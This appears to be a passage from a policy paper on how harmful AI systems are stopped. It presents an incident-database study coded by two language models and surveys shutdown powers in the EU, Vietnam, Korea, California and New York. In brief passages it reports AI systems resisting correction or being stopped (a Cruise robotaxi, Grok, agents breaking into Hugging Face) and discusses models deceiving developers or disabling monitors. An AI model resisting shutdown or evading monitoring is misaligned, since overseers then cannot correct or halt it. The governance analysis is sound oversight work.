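The White House Accord, also from September 2026, is voluntary too, and has the support of the Trump administration and leading frontier developers. Kalkar and colleagues fear that it will devalue independent verification by endorsing a system in which companies choose and pay for their own evaluations. Still, a public promise puts some pressure on a company, particularly if competitors have made the same one, and voluntary arrangements can start much sooner than a law.

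But a voluntary accord gives neither the government nor an evaluator a new legal power to stop a model against its developer's wishes. Officials would have to rely on laws that may not apply, such as the export controls they used against Fable 5. Perez proposes emergency authority to order a stop at the level of computing infrastructure, and an enforceable right for regulators and independent evaluators to see the evidence. With both, an evaluator who found a dangerous model could take the evidence to an authority that could stop it, even if the developer objected.

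## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and by whom

Horizon, Robodebt and the Cruise crash are unusually well documented because courts, inquiries or regulators investigated them, so they may not show what normally happens when an AI system does harm. Perez examined about 1,400 incidents and recorded whether anything stopped the system in each.

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses kept by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003, with a median date in 2024. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and kept the other 1,400 for the study.

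### Two language models as coders

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each read the database's summary and up to eight reports on every incident. Neither saw the other's answers. They had three questions to answer:

1. Was the AI system central to the harm, or only incidental to it?
2. What, if anything, stopped the system?
3. If nothing stopped it, could anything have done so?

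The first question removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. The third had three possible answers: a stop was available but nobody used it, a stop was possible but absent, or no stop was feasible even in principle. For the absent stops, Perez also recorded whether the missing piece was technology or the legal authority to use existing technology.

The models often disagreed, and Perez resolved these cases in a fixed order. Perez's own ruling came first, where there was one, followed by six written rules for borderline cases. Perez settled any remaining disagreements against the paper's thesis that the law does too little, so a doubtful stop counted as a stop. Registering this procedure before applying it to the whole set was a sensible precaution against bias, but an imperfect one, because Perez had already reviewed the models' disagreements on 200 incidents when writing the rules.

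### The 241 stops

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80 per cent), nothing stopped the system. A later apology, software patch or lawsuit did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but under the coding rules a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count as a stop either.

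The other 241 incidents divide as follows:

- **Private decisions (76).** Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts.
- **Orders from regulators or other executive bodies (58).** One was California's suspension of Pony.ai's permit.
- **Court orders (41).** A Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.
- **Cut-offs by a platform or cloud provider (34).**
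- **Automatic cut-offs inside the system (32).**

Stops made with what people usually call a kill switch were the rarest kind. Regulators and courts together made 99 of the 241 stops, compared with 76 made by private decision. Nobody counted how often each kind of body had the chance to stop a system, so these figures don't show that public bodies are better at it.

### Missing authority and missing technology

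Of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, 340 had a means of stopping it that went unused. In the other 632, such a means was possible but not in place. The models and Perez found no case where stopping the system was impossible in principle.

Authority was missing in 506 of those 632 cases and technology in 126. Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job of reviewing or withdrawing it. The categories are blurred, however. Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to COMPAS in 2016 and allowed judges to keep using it, with cautions, so one could reasonably say that a stop was available and the court declined to use it.

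The pattern reverses for physical harm and for autonomous systems:

| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that was not autonomous | 467 | 71 | 87% |
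| System that assisted a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System that acted autonomously | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez counts a system as autonomous, or agentic, if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. This includes a self-driving car but not automatic emergency braking. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky, and the driver died. A regulator with full power to halt the car could not have helped him in the seconds before the crash, when the car needed equipment that could detect the trailer.

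The reversal is large, but it is based on only 64 physical harms and 35 autonomous systems, and Perez did not plan this comparison in advance. The physical harms are also more varied than the label suggests. In 18 of the 51 cases that lacked technology, the system was a chatbot or something similar, and most of the harm was self-harm or resulted from bad medical advice.

Autonomous systems were also stopped more often, in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 23 per cent for systems that assist a human decision and 18 per cent for the rest. Perez does not claim to know why, but one plausible reason is that many of them are vehicles, which regulators already have the power to take off the road.

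Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. These incidents are a weak basis for predicting how often newer agents will resist, because the data end in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

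### How reliable the coding is

In 80 per cent of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system before anyone resolved their disagreements. Chance could explain much of this agreement, because most incidents had the same answer. Two coders who each answered "no stop" at random 80 per cent of the time would both give that answer in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46.

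The two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Their answers differed most often when an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. In 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one model coded a stop as available and the other coded it as absent, so the figures of 340 and 632 are approximate.

The models could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez rechecked 24 such incidents, chosen mostly because they were hard or serious, and changed the coding of five. The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically without help from the rules, the system was not stopped in 83 per cent.

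A rule about deepfakes makes the split between authority and technology less reliable. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a case of missing authority, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a legal right to have it removed. But Perez acknowledged in the same instructions that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, so many of these cases could count as missing technology. The United States has also closed part of the legal gap with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

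Perez tested this rule on the 78 cases where it had settled a disagreement. Moving them all to missing technology would lower the share of missing authority from 80 to 68 per cent. This test understates how much the result depends on the rule, because both models also cited the rule in their reasons for 249 of the 506 authority cases. Moving all 249 would lower the share to 257 of 632 cases, or 41 per cent, and reverse the main finding. Leaving them out altogether would make it 257 of 383, or 67 per cent. Missing authority therefore seems to be the more common gap even without the deepfakes, but the 80 per cent figure depends heavily on one debatable instruction.

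Reporting bias affects every number in the study. A hospital that switched off a faulty triage tool before it hurt anyone would probably never appear in the database. Nobody interrupted 80 per cent of the reported harms, but the uninterrupted share of all AI failures could be much lower.

### Independence and speed

None of this shows whether separating adjudicators from developers makes a timely halt more likely. Perez reports what kind of body stopped each system, but not who had judged earlier complaints about it, whether that adjudicator was independent, or how long the harm had lasted.

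The data lists Robodebt as a system that a court stopped, but does not show the 32 months between the first tribunal ruling and the government backing down. It also counts the Boeing 737 MAX as stopped, although regulators grounded it only after a second crash.

To test whether separation helps, a researcher would need to know when an adjudicator or regulator first had enough evidence to act, how independent that body was, and when the system stopped. Even then, the comparison would be difficult because independent bodies tend to get involved in the worst cases, where the system may be harder to stop or the pressure to stop it may be greater. The sample would also need to include systems halted before the public heard of any harm.

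### Forty laws, standards and company policies

Perez also examined forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company frameworks. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act.

Perez's count makes such requirements look somewhat rarer than they are. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, which require operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services but not to end the conversation. Counting these similar laws as one would change the result from seven of 40 to seven of 28. The survey also leaves out vehicle codes, so it misses California's power to suspend a robotaxi permit.

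Only three of the seven laws provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean laws. The EU leaves that step to private companies. The other four laws restrict a service or a particular use. For instance, if a provider discovers that a customer has altered its system so that the system can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, California's AI Transparency Act requires the provider to revoke that customer's licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for every other customer.

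### Vietnam's power to suspend

Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, divides responsibility for stopping a system more completely than any other national law in the survey. According to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), after a serious incident developers and providers must act promptly to repair, suspend or recall the system, and must notify the authorities. State agencies can also require suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary".

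An event that only poses a risk of significant harm counts as a serious incident, so an agency doesn't have to wait for an injury. Agencies can also suspend the use of a system when an inspection finds that its provider made dishonest declarations. California used a similar ground against Cruise.

Systems already in use when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. Until then, the authority can have any of these systems suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. This is better than the EU's open-ended exemption for older private systems.

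Vietnam's AI law does less to separate development from oversight. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads the state's management of AI, which includes developing national AI infrastructure, inspecting companies and settling complaints. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of duties. The law also does not set out what a provider must prove before a suspended system can run again, though it leaves the details of incident handling to government regulations.

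### Korea's emergency shutdown

Since 2020, Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

The trigger is clear and does not depend on the company's own judgment. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might demand that a company use one it never built. And because every agency has the power, none has a particular duty to watch for danger. Perez doubts that this arrangement could work in a real emergency.

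Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister, after an investigation, order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties. The ministry plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations, and to hold off on fines for at least a year, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI*. The maximum fine for ignoring an order, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is a negligible expense for a large developer.

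### California and New York: reports without a power to halt

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, but neither law lets an official stop the model involved.

Their definition of an incident is good. It includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A California Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

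California gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

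Members of the public can also report incidents in California, according to the bill's text as reproduced by the law firm Sidley. But they cannot obtain developers' reports through public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the office will share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly after companies have removed what they consider trade secrets. From 2027 the office will also publish a summary. The law calls for anonymised totals, so an outside adjudicator would learn little from the summary about whether one developer's model had repeatedly evaded its monitors.

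These laws could still speed up a halt. A single office that collects every report would make evidence less likely to end up with the wrong agency, as it did after the Cruise crash. But Perez points out that neither law specifies what the recipient should do with a report or ensures that the recipient has the expertise to understand it.

If a developer tells California's emergency office that a model has disabled its monitors and is still running, the office can ask the developer to stop the model. If the developer refuses, state lawyers would have to persuade a court to order a halt under some other law, because SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. Both states could improve on this cheaply by naming an official who must decide, within a few days of each report, whether to seek a halt, and by giving that official a clear legal basis for asking a court to order one.
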